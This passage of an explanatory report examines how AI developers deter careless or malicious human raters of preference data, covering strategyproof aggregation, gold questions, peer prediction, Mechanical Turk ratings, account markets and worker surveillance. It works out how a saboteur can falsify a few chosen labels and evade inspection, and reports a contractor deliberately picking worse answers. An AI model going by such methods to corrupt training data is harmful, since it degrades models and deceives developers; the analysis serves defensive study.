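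A method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. With only two styles to choose from, a majority vote is strategyproof and would choose plain. With three or more, by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, the only strategyproof voting rules are those that always follow the same voter or always choose between the same two options. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that any strategyproof training method would amount to such a rule. Following one rater fails when everyone else disagrees with that person, and sticking to two options fails when nobody likes either. In the worst case, k raters get at most 1/k of the average satisfaction the best model would give them, or a tenth for ten raters, however many labels are collected.

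As a compromise, they propose estimating each rater's preferences separately and taking the median for each feature of the answers, with some caution where there is little data. In the example above, the median value for ornate style is 0 whether the tenth rater reports 1 or 10. Raters can still gain a little by lying, but the gain shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons each rater judges. As the numbers of raters and comparisons increase, the model approaches the best one. The method requires each rater's comparisons to cover the full range of possible answers, and assumes that the developer can adjust each feature independently. It also fails if more than half of the raters collude.

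Another option is to charge each rater for the loss their report causes the others, as in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024). Exaggerating would then cost a rater more than it gained them. But few gig workers would take a job in which they might owe money, and Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid payments because they consider them often impractical.

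These methods protect against exaggeration better than against bad aims. A rater who sincerely wants the model to recommend a sponsor's product can report that preference truthfully under a strategyproof method. Using the median limits that rater's influence, but it doesn't distinguish a bought preference from an unusual one.

### Testing raters without an answer key

A platform can test raters with gold questions, compare raters who judged the same pair, have an expert re-judge a sample, or show a rater the same pair twice. The first three methods require a right answer, or at least a usual one, and preference data often has neither.

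Raters might be asked to compare two replies to someone who has just lost a job, one comforting and one practical. If 60 percent of careful raters prefer the comforting one, two of them will agree only 52 percent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). A rater who flips a coin will agree with a careful one 50 percent of the time. On pairs like this, comparing a rater's choices with an expert's hardly distinguishes careful raters from lazy ones.

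Liu and colleagues calculated how many labels even an ideal expert would have to inspect to tell a fully careful rater from one who sometimes guesses. The number was between 100 and 500 in three of the four datasets they examined, and far lower in the fourth, where most pairs had a clear winner. If a rater labels 1,000 pairs a week, an expert might have to redo several hundred of them every week. The company could just hire the expert to do the labelling, but it would then need a way to check the expert. Testing the finished model doesn't identify careless raters either, because developers pool labels from many people and can't trace a fault to one of them.

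Liu and colleagues therefore prefer to repeat questions. A rater who answers at random will give the same answer twice half the time, while a careful rater should nearly always do so, even on a pair that other raters disagree about. For example, suppose a rater reads 80 percent of pairs properly and contradicts themselves on 1 percent of those. If careful readers split 80 to 20 on the pairs, one repeated question is about as informative as 18 expert checks, according to the paper's formulas.

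Real people may be less consistent. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, examined two datasets in which people gave scores from 0 to 100. One person scored the same exchange, a user's "Hello" and the model's greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave the maximum harm score to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor, and zero to the same request in different words. When the same person scored two similar items, the scores differed by at least 15 points in 20 percent of cases in one dataset and 36 percent in the other. Shirking doesn't seem to explain all of the inconsistency, because people who passed attention checks were also inconsistent. Raters may be more consistent when they compare two answers, which is probably easier than placing one on a 100-point scale.

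Removing inconsistent raters also changes the result. When Ghafouri and colleagues filtered highly inconsistent raters out of the dataset on harmful prompts, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6 percent of prompts. The less consistent half of raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half. Random scoring might explain part of this gap, since random scores average 50 and would lower the average for a prompt that most people score at 90. The filter may also have excluded the opinions of people with more permissive views. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering leads to a better reward model.

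A rater who lies consistently passes this filter, and gains influence once it removes honest but inconsistent raters. The same is true of a rater who always picks the longer answer, or who takes "helpful" to mean comforting when the developer meant informative.

Gold questions avoid matters of taste by using only pairs with a clear winner. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper by much of the same team, argues that the answers should be close to certain and that the questions should look like ordinary tasks. It suggests using between a few tens and a hundred questions. A company can find them by taking the pairs on which an existing reward model is most confident and having experts remove the bad ones.

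One study tested this with 90 raters on Prolific, a website that recruits people for studies. Some tasks contained hidden gold questions, which have known answers, and others contained obvious checks, such as an instruction to select the first option. Raters who got all the hidden questions right did better on the rest of the work than those who missed any, and this gap was wider than the one between raters who passed the obvious checks and those who failed them. Hidden questions are therefore better at finding shirkers, but a saboteur who lies only where opinion is divided can pass either kind of check.

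### Ten false labels in a thousand

Suppose a rater labels 1,000 pairs and an inspector re-judges a random 2 percent of them. If the pairs have clear answers, a shirker who guesses every label has an even chance of passing each check, and about a one in a million chance of passing all 20 or so. If a saboteur instead falsifies ten chosen labels and does the other 990 honestly, the inspector has only an 18 percent chance of checking any of the ten (1 − 0.98^10).

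To have a 90 percent chance of seeing at least one of the ten false labels, the inspector would have to re-judge about 206 labels instead of 20. Seeing a false label also doesn't prove that it was deliberate. If the inspector can establish bad faith in only one case out of five, because the others could be a matter of taste, the chance of catching the saboteur by inspecting 20 labels drops from 18 to about 4 percent. For the $4,000 job in the last section, that lowers the price of corruption from about $730 to about $160.

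Having several people judge every pair covers all ten false labels, but how much it helps depends on the pair. Suppose three raters vote and one is a saboteur. Where 95 percent of careful raters would agree, the saboteur's choice wins only about 10 percent of the time, because at least one of the other two has to make the same mistake. Where careful raters split 60 to 40, a saboteur who backs the less popular answer makes it win 64 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent if all three raters were honest. A single false vote therefore has the most effect where careful raters disagree, which is also where a lie is hardest to prove.

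### Bonuses for careful work

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that raters may be inattentive, strategic or ideologically motivated. Proposals for bonus pay mostly address inattentive raters. Liu and colleagues state that they don't assume bad intent, so their model describes a rater who avoids effort.

In this model, a company offers a contract and the rater then decides how much care to take. The rater reads a fraction η of the pairs properly and chooses at random for the rest. Each further increase in care takes at least as much effort as the one before. The company benefits from care but can't observe η. It sees only the results of n checks, such as how often the rater repeated an earlier answer. Ideally, the company would observe η and pay just enough to make the best level of care worthwhile for the rater.

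The paper compares two simple contracts. A binary contract pays a base salary plus a fixed bonus if the rater passes enough checks, for instance $100 for passing at least 90 out of 100. A linear contract pays in proportion to the share of checks passed, for instance $1 per check. Both cost the company more than the ideal because passing the checks depends partly on luck. A careful rater may still miss the bonus, and people who dislike risk want higher pay to compensate.

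The company's loss relative to the ideal shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) under the best binary contract and 1/n under the best linear one, where n is the number of checks. Going from 100 checks to 400 would cut the loss by about 56 percent with a binary contract and 75 percent with a linear one. One can't tell from these rates which contract is better at a given number of checks. Liu and colleagues prove that no contract, however complicated, can approach the ideal faster than 1/n.

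The binary contract is slower because raters who would pass comfortably can take a little less care and still be almost certain of the bonus. They therefore ease off until they are close to the pass mark, where luck matters more. Liu, Cai and colleagues find the same rate for a broader class of tests based on gold questions. If raters didn't adjust their effort, the uncertainty about who passes would shrink exponentially with the number of questions. A linear contract has no mark to aim for, since a bit more care always raises expected pay by the same amount.

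None of this gives a saboteur much reason to stop. A rater who falsifies ten labels can still pass every consistency check and collect the full bonus by giving the same false answer if one of those pairs comes up again. The bonus deters that rater only by adding to what they would lose if caught.

In *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan (2025) model raters who choose both how hard to work and whether to report truthfully. They define three properties that a good payment scheme should have and propose a scheme called Acyclic Peer Agreement, which they "hope to prove" can satisfy all three.

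### Paying raters for matching one another

Peer prediction pays people according to how their reports compare with other people's, so it needs no answer key. The simplest version gives two raters $1 each whenever they choose the same answer. If one reads carefully and reports honestly, the other's best strategy is to do the same, because both are likely to see the same strengths and faults. But they could also earn $1 each every time if both always chose the first answer.

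Later versions correct for this by deducting money for matches between unrelated tasks. Suppose the first answer is better in half of all pairs, and a careful reader spots the better one 90 percent of the time. Two careful raters then agree on a shared pair 82 percent of the time, while one rater's label on one pair matches the other's label on a different pair 50 percent of the time by chance. If the platform pays $1 for a match on the same pair and deducts $1 for a match across different pairs, each rater earns 32 cents per pair on average. Two raters who always choose the first answer earn nothing because their labels match in both cases, and raters who guess at random also earn nothing on average.

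*Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) extends the idea to questions with more than two answers. Under its scheme, honest reporting pays at least as much as any equilibrium, meaning a situation in which nobody gains by changing only their own behaviour. Reporting without doing the work always pays less than honest reporting. *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* (2022) shows that raters who adjust by trial and error, without working this out in advance, also end up reporting honestly when there are two possible answers, if they learn in certain ways.

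These results leave out clues that raters can see at a glance, such as which answer is longer. If two raters always choose the longer answer, they agree on every shared pair. If the longer answer comes first half the time, their choices match only 50 percent of the time across different pairs, so each earns 50 cents per pair instead of the 32 cents for careful reading. They may not need to talk to each other to settle on length. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) analyses this kind of clue and concludes that peer prediction makes things worse, and that occasional checks against the truth are a better basis for pay.

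If two saboteurs collude by reading carefully and reporting the opposite of what they think, they still agree 82 percent of the time and earn the same 32 cents as honest raters.

Most of these schemes also make honesty pay best only on average, which may not be enough to keep a rater honest if they mainly want to reach a bonus threshold. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) is about schemes in which honesty gives the best chance of reaching any given score. It reports that no existing scheme naturally does this without strong assumptions, and presents one that does for questions with two answers.

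Peer prediction is designed mainly to deter raters who want money for little effort. It also penalizes a lone saboteur among honest raters, but only slightly. Each reversed label turns an expected gain of 32 cents into an expected loss of 32 cents, so reversing ten costs the saboteur $6.40. On pairs that split careful readers 60 to 40, reversing a label lowers the chance of a match only from 52 to 48 percent, so reversing ten costs 40 cents. Even a 4 percent chance of losing the $4,000 job, an expected loss of $160, would deter the saboteur far more.

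## Mechanical Turk: an approval rating that stopped working

Losing a job deters cheating more when the next employer learns why it happened. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, many employers added to one shared record of each worker's conduct. The website opened in 2005 and closed permanently on 30 September 2026, according to Amazon's *FAQs* (2026). People and companies, called requesters, posted small tasks such as labelling a photo or answering a survey, and workers did them for a few cents to a few dollars each. Academics relied heavily on the site, so the best evidence about its safeguards comes from surveys and psychology experiments.

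### How the rating controlled access to work

A requester had 30 days to approve a piece of work and pay for it, or reject it and pay nothing. That decision was entirely the requester's, according to Amazon's *FAQs* for workers. A worker's approval rating was the percentage of their submissions that requesters had approved. Requesters could set a minimum rating for a task, with 95 percent as the default. They could also hide the task from anyone below the minimum, according to Amazon's technical guide *QualificationRequirement*. Access to better work was therefore revocable. Workers who fell below 95 percent kept their accounts but could no longer take many tasks.

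The threat of rejection mattered more to new workers than to established ones. A worker with 100 approvals and no rejections would fall below 95 percent after six rejections in a row, while one with 10,000 approvals would fall below it only after 527. An established worker could therefore shirk for quite a while at little risk, as in the model by Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson.

Amazon set every worker's approval rating at 100 percent until the worker had submitted 100 tasks, because a single rejection would otherwise distort it. A 95 percent threshold alone therefore didn't keep out a cheat with a new account. Many requesters also required a minimum number of approved tasks, often 1,000 or 5,000, which worked like the dues in Friedman and Resnick's model. Regulars on worker forums advised newcomers to use their first 1,000 tasks to build a record and not to worry about the money. By one estimate,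 80 percent of the tasks open to new users paid less than 10 cents. A cheat could avoid this requirement by buying an established account.

### Early evidence in its favour

Two experiments published in 2014 suggested that the rating worked well. In the first, 694 American workers took a personality survey. Of these, 458 had ratings above 95 percent and 236 had ratings below it. About 70 percent of each group also received three attention checks, which catch careless people like gold questions do. One check asked whether they had ever had a fatal heart attack while watching television, and about one in six low-rated workers said they had. Among high-rated workers, 2.6 percent failed at least one check, compared with 33.9 percent of low-rated workers. High-rated workers also answered related questions more consistently, whether or not the survey included the checks. The researchers concluded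 that requesters who recruited only high-rated workers could do without attention checks.

The second experiment used new checks, in case experienced workers had recognised the old ones. The researchers again wanted to compare high- and low-rated workers, but in ten days they found only about 30 people rated below 90 percent, even after raising the pay from 70 cents to a dollar. They went ahead with 537 high-rated workers, about half of whom had done no more than 100 tasks and half at least 500. Among those who received the new checks, 71 percent of the less experienced group and 80 percent of the more experienced group passed all three, compared with 97 percent of high-rated workers in the first experiment. The new checks may have been harder, since one required arithmetic, but familiarity with the old ones probably explains part of the difference.

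The shortage of low-rated workers could have meant that bad workers were leaving the site, or that requesters were approving too much work. The researchers thought the first explanation more likely. High-rated workers did better work, but the results couldn't show whether the threat to their rating motivated them or whether they would have worked just as well without it.

### The same threshold eight years later

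In 2018 researchers noticed a surge of nonsense answers on Mechanical Turk and at first blamed bots. Later work traced much of it to people outside the United States who disguised their location to take surveys meant for Americans. *Shape of and solutions to the MTurk quality crisis* analysed 38 studies and found that this kind of fraud had increased but was not new.

*Evaluating CloudResearch's Approved Group as a solution for problematic data quality* (Hauser, Moss and colleagues, 2022) tested whether the old threshold still worked. CloudResearch, a company that helps academics run online studies, had vetted about 165,000 Mechanical Turk workers, approving about 100,000 and blocking the rest. The study compared three groups of 300 people: approved workers, blocked workers, and a standard sample open to any American worker with at least 100 completed tasks and a 95 percent rating. The researchers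 offered everyone $1.25 for a survey of about 12 minutes.

One task asked half the workers what they would pay for a soda from a run-down grocery store, and the other half what they would pay for one from a fancy resort. Answers ranged from nothing to $780,000, and the researchers counted anything above $20 as implausible.

| Measure | Approved | Standard | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention checks passed, out of four | 3.87 | 3.42 | 3.02 |
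| Reading questions answered correctly, out of six | 5.25 | 4.61 | 3.57 |
| Gave an implausible price for the soda | 3.0% | 18.8% | 35.8% |
| Admitted looking up answers when asked not to | 3.3% | 14.6% | 26.1% |

People normally offer to pay more for a soda at a resort. The approved and standard groups did, but the blocked group showed no reliable difference, even after the researchers limited the influence of extreme answers. In the standard group, 72 percent passed all four attention checks, compared with the 80 to 90 percent that Hauser and colleagues describe as usual for workers with the same rating in earlier years.

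Five of the six authors work for CloudResearch, so they had an interest in showing that its vetting beat Amazon's rating, though they registered their plan in advance and published their data. The comparison also favours CloudResearch because the company uses attention tests to decide whom to approve, and people who have passed such tests are likely to pass them again. This may exaggerate the approved group's lead, but it doesn't explain why almost a fifth of workers who met Amazon's standard gave an absurd price for a soda.

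### Why requesters approved bad work

The rating could only identify bad workers if requesters rejected bad work, and they almost never did. Across 40 million submissions made through CloudResearch, requesters rejected 0.5 percent. Of the researchers using the service, 49 percent had never rejected anything, and another 38 percent had rejected less than 1 percent of submissions. Yet studies of survey quality most often find that 8 to 12 percent of responses are poor.

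If those rates applied here and requesters rejected only poor work, they rejected only about one poor submission in 20. A worker who submitted only poor work would then have had an average approval rating of about 95 percent, the threshold meant to exclude such workers. Clicking through a $1.25 survey at random would have lost a worker about 6 cents on average. Commercial requesters may have been stricter than academics, but a worker could build a good rating on academic surveys alone.

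Requesters also had reasons to avoid rejecting work. Many university ethics boards require researchers to pay online workers on the same terms as student volunteers, which rules out rejection. Judging quality takes time and has no agreed standard. Hauser and colleagues also mention the risk of refusing to pay someone who worked in good faith.

For *Tragedy of the Commons*, Xia interviewed 32 academics and ethics board staff and found that many of the academics avoided arguments by paying every worker. One academic had technical evidence that some workers hadn't used the software being studied. The research team refused to pay them, but gave in after they complained. An ethics board director estimated that three-quarters of workers' complaints were aggressive. Requesters also had reputations to protect, because workers rated them on outside websites.

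Approving work took no effort, because Amazon automatically approved anything a requester hadn't reviewed within 30 days. Rejecting a bad survey saved the requester about a dollar and risked a dispute, while most of the benefit went to other requesters, who would have a more accurate rating. One of the academics Xia interviewed compared this to overgrazing on common land. In *Important updates on MTurk marketplace integrity, Worker identity and Requester tools*, Amazon asked requesters to reject poor work, but the request didn't change their incentives.

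Matherly (2019), in *A panel for lemons?*, ran five studies with 1,875 workers and found that requesters' evaluations were biased upward. As a result, ratings hardly distinguished workers except at the very top. Matherly advised raising the minimum approval rating from 95 to 99 percent. The tasks in these studies were largely subjective, which may have made differences in quality harder to see, but preference rating has the same problem.

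A stricter threshold would have helped only a little. If requesters reject one in 20 poor submissions, a worker who does a fifth of their tasks badly still averages a 99 percent approval rating. A stricter threshold also reduces the number of eligible workers. Hauser and colleagues recruited another group with a 99 percent rating and at least 1,000 tasks, but left it out of the analysis, partly because fewer than 3,500 workers on the whole site qualified.

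A higher approval threshold makes it harder for honest workers to recover from a rejection. A worker needs 19 approvals to offset each rejection at a 95 percent threshold, and 99 at a 99 percent threshold. *Managed by code* (2023), a report by the Mechanical Turk workers' organisation Turkopticon, quotes a worker whose rating fell to 96 percent after one requester rejected all 57 of their submissions. The worker expected to need about 5,000 more tasks to get back to 99 percent. Turkopticon petitioned Amazon to count no more than ten rejections a day from a requester who rejected everything.

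Requesters' reluctance to reject work doesn't fully explain why the rating stopped working when it did. The scarcity of low-rated workers in the 2014 study suggests that requesters may already have been lenient. Leniency does little harm while most workers are honest, because even a threshold that excludes nobody admits mostly good workers. It mattered much more once fraudsters arrived in large numbers and could keep good ratings too.

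### Exclusion without rejection

In 2018, CloudResearch began letting researchers pay bad workers and then quietly avoid them. Moss and Litman explain in *The Universal Exclude List* that a researcher adds a worker to a private list, and the software makes that worker ineligible for all the researcher's later studies. The worker keeps the payment and the approval rating. This avoided the main problems with rejecting workers, since no ethics board would object to full payment and the worker had no rejection to dispute.

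Moss and Litman presented the list as gentler than Amazon's own blocking tool. They wrote that an exclusion list would not affect a worker's ability to work for others, whereas Amazon could close a worker's account if several requesters blocked that worker. Robinson's *How to Create a Universal Exclude Worker List* describes a requester who blocked some workers in 2012, was attacked on worker forums, and unblocked them to repair both sides' reputations.

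That changed when CloudResearch began to combine the lists. Hauser and colleagues explain that the company looks for workers whom several researchers have excluded. It considers these exclusions alongside its own tests and technical signs of fraud, such as a suspicious location or repeated attempts from one device, when sorting workers into the approved and blocked groups. A researcher's private decision can therefore help shut someone out of thousands of other people's studies. The combined lists solve the problem that ruined the rating, because researchers will record an honest opinion when doing so has no negative consequences for them.

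Exclusion gives workers less notice and less chance to appeal than rejection did. A rejection appeared on the worker's account, and the worker could write to the requester, who had 30 days to reverse it. This appeal was weak. Turkopticon points out that Amazon never checked whether a rejection was justified, and TurkerView, a website where workers review requesters, found that most rejections came from simple misunderstandings, which the worker then had to sort out. But Moss and Litman's description of the exclusion list mentions no notice to the worker and no appeal, only a space for the researcher to record a reason. Excluded workers might notice only that fewer surveys were available.

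Some blocked workers will have done nothing wrong. Nearly two-thirds of those in Hauser and colleagues' study gave a plausible price for the soda, though a careless person could do that too. Technical evidence can also mislead. Turkopticon describes a worker whom Amazon suspended for two weeks after its software detected two people, the worker and her son, working on the same home network. Amazon admitted the mistake only after Turkopticon took up the case.

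A hidden list also works almost entirely by selecting who takes part, because people can't respond to a penalty they don't know about. It removes shirkers from future studies but gives them little reason to read questions more carefully, and they keep the money they were already paid. An honest worker who misunderstood the instructions never learns to do better.

### When software passes the checks

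Attention checks rely on the assumption that only an attentive person will pass them. Artificial intelligence has undermined that assumption, because workers can paste questions into a chatbot and software can take the whole survey. A 2023 Swiss study found that up to 46 percent of Mechanical Turk workers were using AI for their tasks, according to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI*. Sean Westwood built and tested a program that takes surveys, and concluded that a coherent answer no longer shows that a human gave it, according to the abstract in DC Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025). Verasight, which runs its own survey panel, accepts in *Solving the “existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (2025) that such programs are virtually undetectable by researchers.

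Researchers dispute how often this happens in real surveys. Westwood and a co-author argued in 2026 that the contamination was already substantial. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that the pair didn't first apply the usual methods for discouraging and detecting AI use, so their figure is probably too high. They also argue that finishing one survey is much easier than staying on a well-run panel. Companies such as Prolific and CloudResearch keep a lasting identity for each participant, compare behaviour across surveys, check devices and look for unusual patterns among accounts, so a program would have to build and maintain a believable history. One of the reply's five authors works for Prolific, and another used to advise it.

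Their argument is strongest against someone who wants quick money from many fake accounts, because each account needs its own history. It is weaker against a patient saboteur like the one behind the Jia Tan account, because software can now do much of the routine work of building a good reputation.

CloudResearch now runs its own panel, *Connect*, and invites former Mechanical Turk users to move there. The company says it checks behaviour, devices and signs of AI-written text in every study, not only when a participant joins. It also reports detecting 100 percent of AI bots in its own tests, though those tests can only cover bots the company knows about. Researchers and participants also rate each other. If researchers are as reluctant to give bad ratings as they were to reject work on Mechanical Turk, participants' ratings will drift upwards too, and the panel will depend on its automated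 checks.

Those checks are better at confirming who is taking part than at detecting whether that person is working out the answers themselves. A real person with one account, a laptop the platform recognizes and years of honest answers can still ask a chatbot which of two options to choose, then click that option by hand.

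## Verified accounts on AI-training platforms

Companies that hire people to train commercial AI models usually check their workers' identities. They collect names, identity documents and tax numbers, and some also collect video of the worker's face. Expulsion should be hard to undo because few people can produce a second passport, although the person who passed the checks isn't always the person doing the work.

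Outlier is one of the largest of these platforms. Its owner, Scale AI, supplies training data to clients such as Meta, OpenAI and Google. More than 900,000 freelancers write prompts and rank answers on Outlier, according to *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (October 2026) by the European privacy group noyb. Mercor is smaller and recruits people for their professional experience.

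### How people get in

An Outlier applicant gives a name, address and phone number, then supplies an identity document and tax and payment details. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, an undercover investigation by the reporters Michael Bird and Nathan Schepers, describes these steps as largely automated so that companies can hire quickly. Once the account passes, it is "ready to task". Outlier told the reporters that every contributor must pass identity verification before starting, and that it monitors contributors for suspicious behaviour as they work.

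Mercor offered one writer a job on condition that she sign a contract, undergo a background check and install monitoring software, according to *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The writer, who had lost her marketing work to AI, uses the false name Katya for fear of retaliation. A few weeks before the offer, an AI interviewer called Melvin asked her specific questions about her CV. She joined several hundred people who were writing requests that a user might make, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of what made the answer ideal. Each task took hours and then went to other workers for review.

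After admission, much depends on which projects a worker can access. People who work on Outlier accounts describe them by speciality, such as maths, physics or chemistry, and workers often have to complete training before a project starts. An on-screen timer records how long they take, and reviewers then check the results. Workers may not know what standard they are held to. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of 160 American data workers by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, lists unclear evaluation metrics among their complaints.

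### The market in accounts

Outlier pays according to the worker's country, so an account registered in Germany can earn much more than one registered in India. This creates demand for other people's accounts. Business Insider found at least 100 Facebook groups selling access to real and fake AI-training accounts, according to passages quoted in Briefly's *AI training is booming*. Meta removed about 40 groups and pieces of content after the reporters flagged them. The main AI-training companies ban reselling, and internal documents show that Scale AI has been fighting fraudulent and duplicate accounts for years.

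Bird and Schepers tried to buy a verified account. A seller in a messaging group offered them what he said was a European Outlier account paying $35 an hour, for $70. They paid, then paid another $30 when he asked for it. They gave up when he asked for $50 more, and never received the account. Someone else offered them an Indian account for $25, though such accounts attract few buyers because the pay is so low. The $70 and $25 are therefore asking prices in a market with many swindlers, and possibly neither account existed.

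If the $70 account was real, a buyer could earn the price back in two hours, and even the $150 that the seller eventually wanted would take only a little over four. Swindling raises the real cost above the advertised price, but this protects the platform only a little. If only one seller in five delivered, a buyer would spend an average of $350, or ten hours' pay, for a working account. A 5 percent chance of detection would then deter bribes of up to $17.50, instead of $3.50 at the advertised price, because expulsion costs a cheat no more than a replacement account does.

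Many people work on someone else's account and share the pay instead of buying their own. When the reporters posed as an account owner who would keep 60 percent of the earnings and give the worker 40, six Kenyans got in touch. One told them that the owner of a Canadian account was already giving him half. Another sent images as proof that he had worked on an Italian one. On an account paying $35 an hour, such a worker would get $14 or $17.50 an hour. *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) describes Kenyan data labellers as often earning just a few dollars a day, so the arrangement is worth a lot to the hidden worker. But a worker who loses access to one account may lose only the time it takes to find another owner.

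The owner has more to lose, because a ban is tied to the owner's real name, and so has a reason to choose a worker who won't get the account suspended. The man with the Canadian account blamed most suspensions on poor work, so renting may discourage carelessness. It does little against a saboteur whose false labels look plausible, and if the developer later discovers the damage, the records lead to the owner. People who pose as academics to review scientific papers also use real identities that aren't their own. When AlgorithmWatch asked Outlier whether it could be certain that the people who signed up were the ones doing the tasks, Outlier replied with a general statement about its safeguards.

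Those safeguards evidently catch some people. A man in Kenya who said he managed a team of hidden workers complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts, and said he didn't know why. Replacing them at the $70 asking price would cost $2,800. He still had his team, though, and was looking for more accounts. His story may not be reliable, since he also claimed to be a project lead at Remotasks, Outlier's sister company, which had already left Kenya. Separately, an American student in Germany who works for Outlier told the reporters that the company was banning far more people than before.

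Stricter identity checks don't necessarily remove the worst raters. In *How TikTok Killed the Outlier AI Hustle*, Ukoh (2026) blames social-media creators for a mass suspension of Nigerian freelancers. For months, people had worked quietly from Nigeria, which Outlier didn't allow, by lying about their location. Then videos advertising the work brought a flood of new accounts, Outlier demanded government identity documents, and thousands of accounts froze, including those of the earlier workers. Ukoh's commentary has no evidence on whether these earlier workers had also done bad work, and being in Nigeria doesn't make a rater less careful when comparing two answers in English.

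### Experts without degrees

Even a genuine identity doesn't show that someone has the knowledge a client is paying for. Scale AI trained Google's models through a programme called Bulba Experts, whose contributors were supposed to be authorities in their fields. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* summarises internal documents, obtained by Inc. magazine, about the programme's troubles between March 2023 and April 2024. The documents describe "spam" from contributors, including gibberish, false information and reasoning copied from ChatGPT. In memos, staff were told to refuse or remove people from certain countries, including Egypt, Kenya, Pakistan and Venezuela.

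The more damaging claims come from former workers who are unnamed in the summary. A former manager who had reviewed contributors' work told Inc. that clients asked for people with certain degrees, but nobody verified the degrees. The manager also recalled receiving 800 spammers at once, who filled every available task with rubbish. Others said that many spammers got paid because there were too few people to catch them, and that some returned after being removed.

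Scale AI spokesperson Joe Osborne said that the story was full of inaccuracies and that the documents showed "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam" before anything reached customers (*AI Management*, 2025). If so, the spam cost Scale AI money but didn't harm Google's models. In that reply, Osborne didn't say whether anyone checked degrees. This matters more than the gibberish, which is easy to spot, because a confident wrong answer about chemistry from someone without a chemistry degree could pass a reviewer who doesn't have one either.

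Banning whole countries is a poor substitute for checking individuals. A ban on Kenya excludes Kenyan chemists along with Kenyan spammers, and gives both a reason to look for accounts registered in another country.

### Dismissed for using AI

Supervisors on the Bulba programme were advised to run suspicious work through ZeroGPT, a tool meant to detect text written by ChatGPT. Reviewers on OpenAI's projects are not allowed to use such tools, according to written rules that Cox reported in September 2026. Mercor, which employed two of the contractors Cox interviewed, confirmed that its contracts forbid AI use and said it invests heavily in detecting misuse.

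It is less certain how often workers are dismissed, and Mercor gave no figures. One contractor told Cox that people lose their jobs over it "all the time" and that, among thousands of workers, "tons" had been caught. Another provided what they said was their termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work.

Reviewers who are unsure can post an example in a group chat and ask whether it looks like AI. One contractor said the answer is usually yes. Perhaps most of the suspicious examples really are AI, but colleagues who see only the suspicious example may also agree too quickly. Wrongly flagging even a small share of honest answers matters when most people are honest. Suppose AI wrote 50 of 1,000 answers, and reviewers spot 40 of those but also wrongly flag 5 percent of the honest ones. They would flag about 88 answers, more than half of them written by honest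 people. Looking at many answers from the same person should reduce such errors, unless that person happens to write like a chatbot.

Keeping the signs of cheating secret stops cheats from learning them, but it also leaves an innocent contributor little chance to object. A platform could let contributors contest an accusation without revealing the signs, by showing the evidence to a second reviewer who doesn't know the first one's decision and by asking the contributor to do a similar task live. Without these checks, false accusations will make the threat of dismissal a weaker deterrent.

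A contractor admitted to Cox that they sometimes picked the worst answer to sabotage the training. They had felt guilty at first about doing AI-training work, and they weren't sure the sabotage made much difference, because hundreds of other people were rating prompts too. The admission is anonymous, and outsiders cannot use it to find the labels and check them. It does show that sabotage can come from a contractor already doing the work, not only from an outsider with a large budget.

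The doubt about its effect is reasonable, since other raters will usually outvote someone who picks a plainly worse answer. But money may not be the right way to deter someone who wants the model to fail, because they may cheat for nothing or even give up income to do it. Higher wages would give them more to lose if they were dismissed, but wouldn't change what they want. A developer would do better to limit any one rater's influence.

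### Watching the workers

A document uploaded once doesn't show who is at the keyboard a month later. Platforms can check identity again and record how people work. On 27 October 2026, noyb filed five complaints alleging that Outlier does this illegally, two with authorities in Austria and one each with those in France, Italy and the Netherlands. The group says that Scale AI collects huge amounts of personal data and makes workers undergo invasive biometric checks to earn money.

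*Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) relays a report from Reuters, which saw the complaints. The complaints allege that up to 19 trackers follow people at work and record keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. DiPLab, a research collective in Paris, found that the resulting file could be turned back into a video of the whole session. Workers also have to send identity documents and face video to Persona, a verification company, and the complaints allege that these checks recur without explanation. *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* (Rijo, 2026) reports a further allegation that tracking code from TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook ran while freelancers worked.

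Scale AI rejected the allegations the next day. It says that it discloses its practices and that contributors agree to them. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports this response and notes that regulators have not established any wrongdoing. The contributors' agreement may not be legally sufficient, because European data-protection law requires consent to be freely given, and a worker who refuses may have no work. *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the complaints also accuse Scale AI of not answering requests for personal data.

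Some of the alleged practices would make sense as protection against account-sharing. Repeated face checks make it harder to let somebody else use an account, and a record of typing can show that a long answer appeared all at once, but advertising trackers do neither. A regulator could therefore accept some of the practices and reject others, or accept the purpose but find that the company records far more than it needs.

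Even a full replay of a rating session wouldn't distinguish a saboteur from an honest rater with unusual taste, since both would read the two answers and pick the less popular one.

Storing all this information puts workers at risk even if they never break a rule. Mercor faces at least seven class-action lawsuits after a data breach at a third party, according to OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026). The breach allegedly exposed recorded job interviews, facial data and screenshots of workers' computers. One suit also accuses Mercor of unlawfully sharing background checks with partners, according to a press report reproduced by BHRRC, a business and human rights organisation. No court has yet ruled on these allegations. Workers can't change their faces as they would a leaked password, and stolen identity records might help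 someone else pass the next platform's checks.

### Insecure work as a weak bond

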